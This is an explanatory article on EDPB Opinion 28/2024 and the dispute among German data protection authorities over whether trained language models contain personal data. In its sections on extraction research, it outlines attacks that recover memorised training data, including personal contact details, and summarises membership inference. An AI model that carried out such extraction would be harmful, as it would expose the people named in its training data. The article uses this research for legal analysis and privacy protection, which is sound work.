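# EDPB Opinion 28/2024 on AI models and the positions of the German data protection authorities

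## The German dispute over language models and the Irish request, up to December 2024

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted Opinion 28/2024, on artificial intelligence and data protection, on 17 December 2024. Europe's national data protection authorities use the Board to agree on how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked the Board when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, when the developer or user of such a model does not need people's consent, and what happens to a model whose training broke the law.

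The German data protection authorities already disagreed about language models before the EDPB issued its opinion. Germany has a Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) and independent authorities in each of its sixteen states. In July 2024 the Hamburg authority declared that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain no personal data. In October the Baden-Württemberg authority published a much more guarded view. The two papers could leave a company with offices in both states unsure whether the GDPR applied to the model on its server.

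### What depends on the answer

Under Article 4(1) GDPR, information is personal data if it is "relating to" a living person whom somebody has identified or could identify. The GDPR calls that person the data subject. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Processing covers a very wide range of operations, including mere storage. The controller needs a legal basis from Article 6(1) for each processing activity. Private companies mostly rely on consent, a contract with the data subject, or legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if it passes a three-step test.

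Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering cost, time and the technology available at the time. Where no such means exist, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply. In *Breyer*, its 2016 judgment on the IP addresses of website visitors, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a means does not count if the law forbids it or if it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour.

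A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters, often billions of them. Both German authorities accepted that training on texts about living people is processing of personal data, and that producing a chatbot's answer about a living person can be too. They disagreed about whether the file itself contains personal data.

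If the model file contains personal data, a company that keeps it on a server is processing data about everyone in it and needs a legal basis. Those people can demand access to the data (Article 15), correction (Article 16) and erasure (Article 17), and can direct the demand at the model itself. A developer's unlawful use of training data may then also become a problem for the customer who runs the model. If the file contains no personal data, none of this applies until somebody types in a question. The difference would matter most for erasure. The BfDI's activity report for 2024, *33. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2025), explains that a simple "search and delete" fails on a trained model because it is not always clear how the model represents the information.

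### Hamburg's three theses

On 15 July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI, or the Hamburg authority) published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. The paper is based on a distinction between an LLM and the AI system around it, and its theses concern only the LLM. A chatbot, for example, is an AI system that contains an LLM, a user interface, input and output filters, and perhaps a link to a database or search engine.

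1. LLMs store no personal data, so merely storing one is not processing under the GDPR. Where the surrounding system does process personal data, above all in its output, it must comply with the GDPR.
2. The rights of data subjects cannot relate to the model. They can relate to the input and output of the system.
3. Training an LLM with personal data must comply with the law, but a violation during training does not make it unlawful to use the model in an AI system.

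The technical argument starts from tokens, the fragments into which a program cuts a text before it enters an LLM. A token is usually smaller than a word and larger than a letter. The program draws tokens from a fixed stock of some tens of thousands and turns each into a number. The Hamburg authority gives the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied), which becomes "M", "ia", " Mü", "ller", " hat", " gel", "ogen" and a full stop. Some of these tokens also appear in different sentences. For example, "gel" followed by "ogen" forms the word for "lied", but followed by "b" it forms "gelb" (yellow). Training adjusts the mathematical relations between tokens, which the Hamburg authority calls embeddings, so that in certain contexts "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would give "Mühe" (effort). On this account, the model contains only tokens and probabilities,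 not the name Mia Müller, and it generates each answer anew instead of retrieving a stored record.

Critics had compared embeddings to encrypted data, which remain personal data for anyone who has the key, and argued that the same should apply to embeddings. The Hamburg authority replies in the paper that encryption maps every plaintext to exactly one ciphertext and back, whereas no key restores the complete training data from a model.

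The legal argument depends on the word "relating" in Article 4(1). Data can be personal without looking it. A library card that shows only a row of digits, for example, is personal data for anyone with access to the library's database. The Hamburg authority reviews information that the CJEU had treated as personal: IP addresses, a candidate's examination answers, an official's legal memo on an application for residence, vehicle identification numbers, and the "TC string", a code in which the online advertising industry records a user's consent choices. Each of these, it argues, stands in for the identity, characteristics or circumstances of a particular person, or for an object belonging to that person. Their function is targeted association. The fragment "ller" has no such function, and neither does its statistical tendency to follow "Mü", which is a fact about the German language. Since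 there is no link to a person, the authority concludes that the question of "means reasonably likely" in Recital 26 does not arise.

Researchers had nevertheless got models to reproduce passages from their training data, including names and contact details. Relying on *Breyer*, the Hamburg authority argues that such extraction would be a disproportionate means of identifying people and possibly an illegal one. It notes that a plausible statement about a person does not prove memorisation, since a model can produce a true sentence by chance. Extracting training data typically requires a deliberate "privacy attack", which takes expertise and time. To tell a memorised passage from an invented one, the attacker must compare the output with the training data, which developers seldom publish in full. Nasr and colleagues had put the cost of their 2023 attack at 200 dollars, but the authority answers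 that this covers only the 25 million queries and leaves out the skill, the working time and the comparison with nine terabytes of partial training data. Developers also respond to attacks with new safeguards, and deliberately overcoming these may be a crime under section 202a of the German Criminal Code, which punishes data espionage.

The Hamburg authority's position was convenient for companies. In its view, if the developer of a purchased model had no legal basis for its training data, only the developer is responsible for the violation. Keeping an LLM on one's own server is "not relevant under data protection law". If a company's chatbot gives false information about a person, that person can demand access, correction and, where the conditions are met, erasure, but only for the chatbot's inputs and outputs. The authority still tells operators to install filters against extraction, in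 line with its premise that output remains subject to the GDPR. It also requires a legal basis from anyone who fine-tunes a model, that is, trains it further, with personal data.

Hamburg could cite one other authority in support of its position, the Danish data protection authority. In guidelines of October 2023, the Danish authority took the view that an AI model does not itself contain personal data and is merely the result of processing such data. It compared the model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and aggregated figures.

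### Baden-Württemberg and other objections

The State Commissioner in Baden-Württemberg (LfDI) addressed the Hamburg and Danish view in version 2.0 of its discussion paper on legal bases for AI, *Rechtsgrundlagen im Datenschutz beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, dated 17 October 2024. Without rejecting that view outright, the LfDI writes that even someone who shares it must assess, before offering a model to others, whether those others can connect it to identifiable people. Relying on an article by the legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel, it says this assessment must cover the whole system, including what users can get out of it with particular prompts. The LfDI concludes that third parties can establish such a connection, and that whether technical measures effectively block the prompts depends on the individual case.

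The LfDI would attribute statements about people to the provider only where the provider could reasonably expect the prompt, such as "Who is [name]?", and not where the question already contains the person's date and place of birth, home town and the date of an alleged offence. On common names, the LfDI reasons that if a user asks a chatbot for a person's birthday and gets a wrong date, the name probably occurs many times in the model and belongs to no identifiable individual, unless the context of the question singles one out.

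The two authorities disagree about attacks on models. Hamburg treats them as too laborious to matter. The LfDI describes membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whose data were in the training set, and model inversion, in which the attacker tries to recover information about the training data from what the model has learned. It says that if such attacks on a system are possible, the model itself may be personal data. It expects the controller to assess whether they are likely enough to matter, and to reassess this regularly because cost and technology change. In support, the LfDI cites Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards, who argued in their 2018 article *Algorithms that Remember* that vulnerability to these attacks could bring a model under data protection law.

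Under the LfDI's approach, offering a trained AI system to others can itself count as processing the training data, depending on how far the system still "contains" them. German data protection law also has a "double door" principle, under which the party that hands over data and the party that receives them each need a legal basis. If a system processes its training data anew with every use, the company using it therefore needs its own legal basis. Hamburg, by contrast, had said that the developer's violations were not such a company's concern. The LfDI called its paper work in progress and warned that this version might soon be outdated, since further European guidance was expected.

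Hamburg's token argument was open to several objections. A single letter carries no information about Mia Müller either, but letters arranged in a file can. In a footnote citing the lawyer Flemming Moos, the LfDI makes the corresponding legal point that personal data need not be present in a recognisable form, and that one has to check whether they persist as tokens, vectors or probabilities. The case law on when information "relates" to a person also covers more than the information's function. In *Nowak*, the examination case on which Hamburg relies, the CJEU held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Parameters that lead a model to state a true fact about a named individual could meet this test by content alone, regardless of what they were designed for.

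Hamburg's best reply is that a text file returns exactly what someone wrote into it, while a model composes its answers by probability. That may well settle the matter for a person whose name appeared once in the training data, but not for passages that the model has memorised. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), which the Hamburg paper cites, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some with names, telephone numbers and email addresses. The Hamburg authority describes reproduction as something observed in models fine-tuned for specific tasks, but GPT-2 had not been fine-tuned in this way. The reply on encryption also overlooks memorised passages, since nobody has to restore a whole training set to extract one person's telephone number from the model.

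The argument from disproportionate effort is also incomplete. Comparing output with nine terabytes of training data is a burden for an outside researcher who wants to prove memorisation, but the developer already has the data, and Recital 26 counts the controller's means as well as those of other people. People who see their own address on the screen also do not need the training set to recognise it. The criminal-law argument is stronger, because *Breyer* excludes forbidden means, but section 202a requires that the attacker overcome a protection against access. The argument is therefore weak where a model reproduces a passage in reply to an ordinary question, or where the developer has published the parameters for anyone to download.

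### How Germany speaks on the Board

Each member state has one vote on the Board, so Germany has to form a single position from the views of its federal and state authorities. Sections 17 and 18 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), which the Berlin authority reprints in *Bundesdatenschutzgesetz* (2025), set out how it does this. The BfDI is Germany's "joint representative". The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, elects the head of one state authority as deputy for five years. In matters on which only the states may legislate, or which concern the organisation or procedure of state authorities, the BfDI must let the deputy negotiate and vote if the deputy requests it.

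Before Germany submits a common position, the federal and state authorities must give one another an early chance to comment and must share all relevant information. The BfDI's own account, *Procedures for the cooperation of supervisory authorities in Germany and Europe*, describes consensus as the aim and the statutory steps as what follows if it fails. Section 18 BDSG sets them out:

- The lead authority proposes a position. If there is none, the BfDI and the deputy do so together.
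- If the BfDI and the deputy cannot agree on a proposal, the deputy decides in the matters that belong to the states and the BfDI decides in all others.
- The proposal becomes the basis for negotiation unless the authorities adopt a different position by simple majority. The Federation and each state have one vote, seventeen in all, and abstentions do not count.

The common position binds both representatives. They agree on negotiating tactics between themselves, and if they cannot, the deputy again decides in state matters and the BfDI in all others. The meaning of "personal data" in an EU regulation is hardly a matter reserved to the states. The BfDI's proposal on AI models would therefore have prevailed over the deputy's, and Hamburg, with one vote in seventeen, could have changed that proposal only by winning over a majority.

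It is unknown whether there was a vote. The BfDI, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, writes in the activity report for 2024 that she and her staff were "intensively" involved in drafting and adopting the opinion. She does not say what she argued for, and Germany's stance in the negotiations is not public. Her staff were, however, co-rapporteurs for the Board's October 2024 guidelines on legitimate interest, on which the opinion builds.

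### The Irish request

Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead authority under the GDPR. In June 2024 Meta, at the DPC's request, postponed its plan to train AI on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users. In August the DPC took X, formerly Twitter, to the Irish High Court. X was using its European users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and it undertook to suspend its use of the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended on 4 September 2024, when X agreed to keep to that undertaking permanently. The agreement covered only those posts and did not settle the legal questions, which the DPC referred to the Board the same day.

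It used Article 64(2) GDPR, which allows any supervisory authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission to ask the Board for an opinion on a matter of general application or with effects in more than one member state. The Board reproduces the request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Its four questions were, in substance:

1. Does a finished AI model trained on personal data in all cases fall outside the definition of personal data? If so, from what stage, and can it lose that status again? If not, when does it fall inside, and how can a controller show that its model processes no personal data?
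2. How should a controller who relies on legitimate interest to create or develop a model demonstrate that this basis is appropriate, both for data collected from the data subjects and for data obtained elsewhere?
3. How should a controller demonstrate the same for processing after training, in the model or in a system built on it?
4. If unlawfully processed personal data went into a model, what does this mean for the lawfulness of its later use, where the model processes personal data and where it does not?

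Question 1 closely resembles Hamburg's claim that LLMs store no personal data, but it adds the decisive words "in all cases" and covers AI models generally. Question 4 covers Hamburg's claim that unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of later use. The Board later answered no to the first of the four questions. One reason the DPC gave for its request was that the national authorities had "no harmonised position" so far, and the papers from Copenhagen, Hamburg and the LfDI in Stuttgart support this.

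The Board has eight weeks to adopt an opinion under Article 64(2), starting on the day its chair and the requesting authority consider the file complete. The chair can add six weeks for a complex matter. The Board records 13 September 2024 as the day the file was complete, and the chair used the extension, so the deadline was 20 December. The Board also had to check that the request was admissible. It found that AI models raise general and novel questions of interpretation, that they affect people throughout the European Economic Area, and that it had not yet given an opinion on the matter.

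On 5 November the Board held an online event for companies, associations and other interested parties. In a statement of 10 December Bitkom (2024), the association of Germany's digital economy, complained that the Board had not sought a real dialogue with business. It feared that the opinion would accept legitimate interest as a basis for AI training only in exceptional cases. Companies would then have to ask for consent, which people can withdraw at any time, or anonymise their data, which is not always technically possible and is costly for smaller firms. Bitkom reported that 70 per cent of companies saw data protection violations as the greatest risk in using AI, and called for binding and transparent consultation procedures. The opinion did not impose the restriction Bitkom had feared.

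The Board adopted the opinion on 17 December 2024 and published it the next day. The cover of the German translation mistakenly gives 2 December as the adoption date; Bitkom was still waiting for the text on 10 December.

The Board addresses the opinion to the supervisory authorities, which are to take "utmost account" of it when they use their investigative powers, and describes it as a framework for assessing individual cases. If an authority ignores it, any other authority concerned or the Commission can bring the matter before the Board under Article 65(1)(c) GDPR, and the Board's decision in that procedure is binding. The opinion itself does not bind companies or courts. National courts and the CJEU can interpret the GDPR differently, though in practice, as Bitkom noted with some concern, they look to the Board for guidance.

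## The opinion's test for an anonymous model

In answer to the DPC's first question, the Board decided that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous but is not always, and that supervisory authorities must examine each model individually. The Hamburg authority, by contrast, had given a single answer for all LLMs. Paragraphs 27 to 58 of the opinion set out what authorities should look for.

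### How a model can contain personal data

In paragraph 29 the EDPB gives two examples of models that are never anonymous: a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate it, and a model designed to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training. The rest of the analysis concerns models not designed for such a purpose. It is not obvious which group a general chatbot belongs to, since its developer expects it to answer questions about politicians and actors.

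The Board writes in paragraph 31 that even without such a design, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The parameters look nothing like the original text, but someone may still be able to extract the information. In paragraph 37, it adds that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection, and that the data someone obtains may be inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically. This is incompatible with Hamburg's token argument, because a model is not anonymous if somebody can obtain the information by means they are reasonably likely to use, even if its individual numbers are meaningless.

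### The two-part test

Paragraph 43 contains the test. Two things must be "insignificant":

1. "the likelihood of direct (including probabilistic) extraction of personal data" about people whose data the developer used to train the model, and
2. the likelihood of anyone "obtaining, intentionally or not, such personal data from queries".

Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", considering all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. By extraction the Board mainly means deducing data from the model itself, with little or no use of its query interface. The likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries covers ordinary use as well as attacks, including cases where a user comes across somebody's address by accident. The word "insignificant" comes from the CJEU's case law, including *Breyer*, and does not mean zero.

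The words "for any data subject" make the test demanding. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025), reads them to mean that the likelihood must be insignificant for every individual, so the whole model can lose its anonymity if it makes one public figure identifiable. On this reading, few general chatbots would pass, since almost all of them can output the birthplace of a well-known head of government.

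Paragraph 38 is worded more strictly. Under it, the authority should check for sufficient evidence that personal data from the training "cannot be extracted" with reasonable means, and that no output relates to the people whose data the developer used. The two paragraphs are consistent on extraction, because both exclude means that nobody is reasonably likely to use, but less consistent on outputs. If a user asks a chatbot to translate an e-mail about a colleague who also appears in the training data, the output relates to that colleague, and the model would fail paragraph 38 read literally. Paragraph 43 is the better guide, because it is introduced as a summary ("In sum") and concerns what people can obtain from the model, which excludes what the user has just typed in.

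Which means are reasonably likely depends on objective factors, which the Board lists in paragraph 41:

- the training data, the model and the training procedure, for example how unique and precise the records are
- the context of release and use, including limits on access and legal safeguards
- additional information that would allow identification and that the person in question may have
- the cost and time of getting such information
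- the technology available at the time, and its development.

The authority must also consider people who were not meant to have access to the model, and paragraph 44 requires it to take direct access into account. A filter in a chatbot's interface may stop the chatbot from giving out a telephone number, but it does not change the model's parameters. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download.

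Under paragraph 46, an authority may reach different conclusions about a public model and an internal one. An unknown number of people can attack a public model with unknown methods, whereas only employees can use an internal one. The authority may therefore accept less testing and less resistance to attack for an internal model, so the same model could count as anonymous while it is internal but not once it is public.

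### The evidence a developer can offer

The EDPB lists evidence that an authority may consider. The list is not exhaustive, and no item on it is decisive.

- **Sources.** Did the developer choose relevant sources, exclude unsuitable ones and try to avoid personal data?
- **Data preparation.** Did the developer consider anonymous or pseudonymised data, and filter out irrelevant personal data before training?
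- **Training method.** Regularisation discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely. The Board attaches particular weight to privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any given result by at most a fixed factor, usually written e^ε. A small ε gives strong protection, though less for a person who appears in many records.
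- **Output measures.** These make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but may not affect direct extraction.
- **Audits and attack tests.** The developer can submit code reviews and tests against known attacks, including membership inference and model inversion. Passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks it covered.
- **Documentation.** This should include any data protection impact assessment, the advice of the data protection officer, the measures taken for each data source, the ratio of training data to parameters, and who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

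In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) describe differential privacy as costly and harmful to a model's usefulness. Removing personal data before training is cheaper, but they note that it scales poorly to very large, uncurated collections of text.

If the authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, paragraph 57 allows it to find a breach of the accountability principle in Article 5(2) GDPR. A developer who claims anonymity without good records therefore takes a legal risk even if nobody extracts personal data from the model. The BfDI later held a consultation on how to apply the test.

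### What researchers have extracted

The research that the Board cites includes the attack on ChatGPT whose cost Hamburg had disputed. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) attacked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They made it stop behaving like a chatbot and recovered over 10,000 different passages of training data word for word. A passage counted only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched their collection of web text. They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal information such as telephone numbers and addresses, and found memorised personal information in 16.9 per cent. The attack did not work on any of the other commercial models they tried.

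Another of their experiments is more relevant to the Board's test. They took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had revealed under attack and gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each as an ordinary prompt. It completed only 3.5 per cent of the passages exactly. A closely related model with less training as a chatbot completed 75 per cent. Ordinary tests of the chatbot would have missed nearly all of this memorised text, so failing to find any is weak evidence that the model has memorised nothing, unless the developer also tests the underlying model.

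More recent studies deal specifically with personal data. They mostly use small, open models, often because the training data are public and researchers can check the models' output against them. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 genuine e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of the Pythia models. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7 per cent.

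Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, doubt that such results show memorisation. If the prompt contains a person's name and the addresses at a company follow a pattern, a model can guess the address without having seen it. The researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. The largest model reproduced 1.08 per cent of the e-mail addresses and 0.23 per cent of the telephone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt usually contained most of the answer, for example a fax number that differed from the telephone number by one or two digits. Without such hints, the success rate fell to almost zero. The researchers had access only to the models' outputs, so their results do not cover direct extraction, the first part of the Board's test.

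Nazare and colleagues, writing in October 2026, used somewhat newer models and also tested them in German. They took English web texts that contained 4,695 e-mail addresses and 3,000 telephone numbers, gave each model the 200 tokens before the address or number, and then repeated this with a machine translation. They searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no copies.

| Model | E-mail addresses, English prompt | E-mail addresses, German prompt | Telephone numbers, English prompt | Telephone numbers, German prompt |
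|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 | 183 | 388 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 193 | 285 | 10 |
| GPT-J 6B | 726 | 109 | 495 | 5 |

Tests in one language are therefore not enough for a German authority. The figures probably overstate memorisation because Nazare and colleagues, unlike Luo and colleagues, did not separate out hints in the prompt. The developers of Llama and Qwen have also not disclosed their training data, so researchers can only infer that it included these texts. Rewording the English prompts cut the number of recovered e-mail addresses to between a quarter and a third of the original number. An attacker would thus often need the original text, and someone who has the original page usually has the address already, unless its owner has since removed it.

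That objection does not apply to an experiment in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), in which researchers gave GPT-J 5,000 nearly empty prompts that contained no names. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different e-mail addresses from the Enron e-mails, a public collection of an American company's correspondence that was part of the training data. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the Enron e-mails are an unusually rich source of addresses. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-verbatim passages of books from commercial models by four developers, but does not test for personal data.

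These results contradict Hamburg's claim that LLMs as such store no personal data. They do not show that a model retains data on everyone mentioned in its training data, and they give little evidence of how much personal data can be obtained from the largest commercial models of late 2026.

### What membership inference proves

The Board lists membership inference both as a way to extract information from a model and as an attack to test for. To infer whether a text was in the training data, the attacker usually measures how well the model predicts it, assuming that the model predicts training texts better than others. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), which the Board cites, argues that this cannot prove to a court that a developer used a particular text. To prove it, one would have to know how often the method wrongly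 identifies a text as training data, and therefore how the same model would have behaved without the text. Outsiders do not know the training data, and retraining a large model without the text is too expensive.

Comparing the text with texts written after the training ended does not help either, because newer texts differ in subject and vocabulary, and a model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues accept as proof the extraction of long passages, watermarks, or "canaries", which are random strings that an author adds to a text before publication. Suppose the author adds a random nine-digit number, and the model later ranks it among the 1,000 most likely of the billion possible numbers. If the model had not been trained on the text, the chance of this would be at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million.

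A developer knows the training data and can plant canaries or hold back comparable records before training, so the Board can reasonably expect developers to run such tests. But a weak result from an outsider's attack on a finished model is poor evidence that the model is anonymous. When Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on texts with e-mail addresses, the scores lay between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores don't show whether the models retained little about the texts or the methods were too weak to detect what they retained.

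### EDPS v SRB and the draft guidelines on anonymisation

In September 2025 the CJEU decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's authority for failing banks. The Court endorsed a "relative" approach, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The SRB had argued that it did not have to tell people about a recipient who could not identify them. The Court rejected this because the duty to inform arises when the controller collects the data, and the data were personal for the SRB at that point. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* apply the judgment and set out its limits.

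The limit on transfers matters more for AI models. If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data on and cannot rule out that the recipient has the means to identify people, the data are personal for the transfer, for the recipient and indirectly for the sender. The developer of an open-weight model therefore cannot rely on its own inability to identify people if some of those who download the model can identify them.

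For the technical assessment, the EDPB proposes three criteria. The data should not contain a unique combination of attributes belonging to one person, be linkable to other data about the same person, or allow a "specific and meaningful" inference about an individual. Data that meet all three are anonymous; otherwise, further analysis is needed. The Board expressly applies the last criterion to AI models, which people can prompt with what they already know about someone to learn more.

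An inference counts only if it depends on that person's data. To check this, the Board suggests comparing the model with one trained in the same way on the same data, but without John Smith's records. If the second model reveals as much about John Smith as the first, the inference rests on general patterns and not on his data. A model's guess at an e-mail address based on a company's usual format would therefore not count. The comparison requires a second training run, which is expensive for a large LLM. Zhang and colleagues rejected membership inference as proof because of the same expense. The Board also allows a developer to trace how the model reached the inference. If neither the comparison nor the tracing is possible, the developer may show that general knowledge would have been enough.

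The Board confirms that anonymisation must work for every person in a dataset unless the holder treats the anonymous part separately. Such separation is hardly possible with a model's parameters. The Board also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data become personal again.

These guidelines are still a draft. The Board adopted them for consultation on 7 July 2026, and according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the consultation was open until 30 October. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version is to replace the 2014 guidance that the opinion refers to.

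### "Mia Müller hat gelogen" under the test

Hamburg's example shows how the test works. Many people share the name Mia Müller, so suppose that the web page where someone calls her a liar also includes her employer and town, and that a developer trains an LLM on that page.

If the developer publishes the parameters, the authority has to consider anyone who might download them, including journalists and former colleagues who know the background. Filters offer little protection, since users can run the model without them. The developer would have to show that neither analysing the parameters nor prompting the model is likely to yield the accusation. It may be able to show this if the sentence appeared on a single page and it trained the model with differential privacy. If hundreds of pages repeated the sentence, the model is much more likely to have memorised it. Even if Mia Müller's data is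 safe, the model fails the test if it reveals somebody else's personal data.

If a company keeps the model in-house and employees use it only through a chat window, fewer people have access, they have fewer ways to extract personal data, and an output filter is more effective. The authority must still consider the administrators who can open the file, colleagues who know Mia Müller, and the possibility of a leak. With good documentation, this model could pass the test that the published one fails. Under *EDPS v SRB*, a model might be personal data for its developer but anonymous for a customer who has no reasonable means of extracting such data from it. The result for that customer would be close to Hamburg's, though for a different reason.

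Hamburg holds that a token such as "ller" relates to nobody, so its analysis never reaches the question of what means people have to identify someone. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, offer four replies to Hamburg and the Danish authority. First, the storage format is irrelevant under the GDPR. Second, an LLM can answer a question about a named person, unlike a statistical report. Third, personal data need not be accurate. Fourth, information about people can be edited inside a model, which in their view shows that the model contains it.

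For the last point they altered GPT-J so that it named Macron instead of Trump as president of the USA. It gave the new answer to the original question but still answered "Trump" when they worded the question differently. The experiment shows that the model holds a fact about a very famous man and that the fact is hard to remove, but it does not show whether the model holds any facts about Mia Müller. The comparison with a statistical report is the strongest of the four replies, because it concerns what users can obtain, which the Board's test also depends on. For Nolte and colleagues too, the answer depends on whether someone is reasonably likely to identify a person through the model, so they do not claim that every LLM is personal data.

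Hamburg's fallback arguments, that attacks take too much effort and may be illegal, can count under the EDPB's test, but the developer must support them with evidence about the particular model. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will not, for instance because an attacker is outside the reach of EU law. A ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, so the licence terms of an open-weight model would not be enough on their own. The EDPB's draft supports Hamburg on one point, the difficulty of recognising memorised text. An attack does not count as effective if the attacker obtains a correct result but can only guess which of many results it is.

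## Legitimate interest and unlawfully processed training data in the opinion

A developer that trains a model on personal data needs a legal basis for the training, even if the finished model passes the anonymity test. Most private developers rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB explains in paragraphs 59 to 108 of the opinion how authorities should examine this basis. Paragraphs 109 to 135 deal with models trained without a valid legal basis. The GDPR does not rank its legal bases, but a controller that relies on legitimate interest must document that it has passed all three steps of the test: it pursues a legitimate interest, it needs the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the data subjects do not override the interest it pursues.

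### The interest

Under paragraph 68, an interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The Board's examples are developing a chatbot to assist users, building a fraud detection system, and improving threat detection in an information system. An interest in profiling children for advertising would not be legitimate, because the EU's Digital Services Act forbids it.

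The Board also lists intellectual property among the laws that authorities should consider "as the case may be". Gibson Dunn's *Unboxing the EDPB’s Opinion on AI Models* (2024) objects that copyright owners are often not the people whose data the developer uses. It warns that even an accidental breach of a software licence could make training unlawful under data protection law, though the Board does not say this.

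Developers of general-purpose models often find it difficult to state their interest precisely because they do not know how customers will use the models. Under paragraph 64, they should still describe the type of model, its expected functions and what they know about its later use, for example whether they intend to sell it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that these developers state their objective, such as commercial use or scientific research, and whether the model is for internal or external use. Almost any developer can do that, so the outcome usually depends on the other two steps.

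### Necessity

The processing must serve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way of achieving it. Under paragraph 73, processing personal data is not necessary if a model that involves no personal data would also achieve the purpose. A manufacturer that wants to predict when its machines will break down can probably train a model on sensor readings alone, in which case it has no reason to include the operators' names. Authorities should also check whether the amount of personal data is proportionate.

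Gibson Dunn considers this too strict for LLMs. They need enormous amounts of text, which in practice comes from the web and mentions people throughout. The firm argues that it would seriously impede training if each developer had to prove every time that it could not have trained its model without personal data.

But under paragraph 73, an alternative counts only if it is reasonably available and "just as effective", and developers do not have to accept a much worse model. The EDPB adds in the draft guidelines that data minimisation, the GDPR's rule against collecting more personal data than the purpose requires, does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. However, a developer may have to narrow its collection criteria instead of scraping the internet broadly. In practice, an LLM developer must therefore consider whether it could have collected less data or replaced some of it with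 synthetic data. Developers can answer that question, but the EDPB does not say how much loss of quality they must accept.

Necessity can also depend on whether the controller knows the data subjects. The Board refers to the CJEU's 2024 judgment on a Dutch tennis association that had passed its members' data to sponsors. The Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. Tsakiliotis, in *Die Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten zum Training von KI-Systemen aufgrund „berechtigter Interessen“*, concludes that a platform that can easily ask its users for consent must do so before training on their data. Legitimate interest would then remain available mainly for public data from third parties. The Board does not draw this conclusion. It calls the judgment a source of "some considerations" and notes that the case concerned disclosure to third parties.

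### Balancing and reasonable expectations

In the third step, the controller weighs its interest against the effects on data subjects. These include loss of control over their data, and possibly self-censorship if people feel that companies collect everything they write. The Board also lets the controller count benefits, such as better access to information or healthcare. The weight of the effects depends on the kind of data, the number of people, whether they include children, and what the model may later do. If a chatbot processes both training data and its users' messages, the authority must consider the two groups separately.

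The legitimate interest test depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. Under paragraph 92, people are less likely to expect the processing if the company fails to inform them, but mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself create the expectation. Gibson Dunn asks what the duty to inform is for, if not to shape expectations. The Board does consider the information as one factor. If it were enough alone, a company could satisfy this part of the test by adding a sentence to a privacy policy that few people read.

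A company that trains on its own users' posts has a direct relationship with those users, so it can write to them before training starts and offer a way to refuse. Authorities can look at the nature of the service and the privacy settings the users chose. Scraped data usually involves no such relationship, and some people do not even know that information about them is online. The Board therefore asks where the data came from, whether they were public and who published them.

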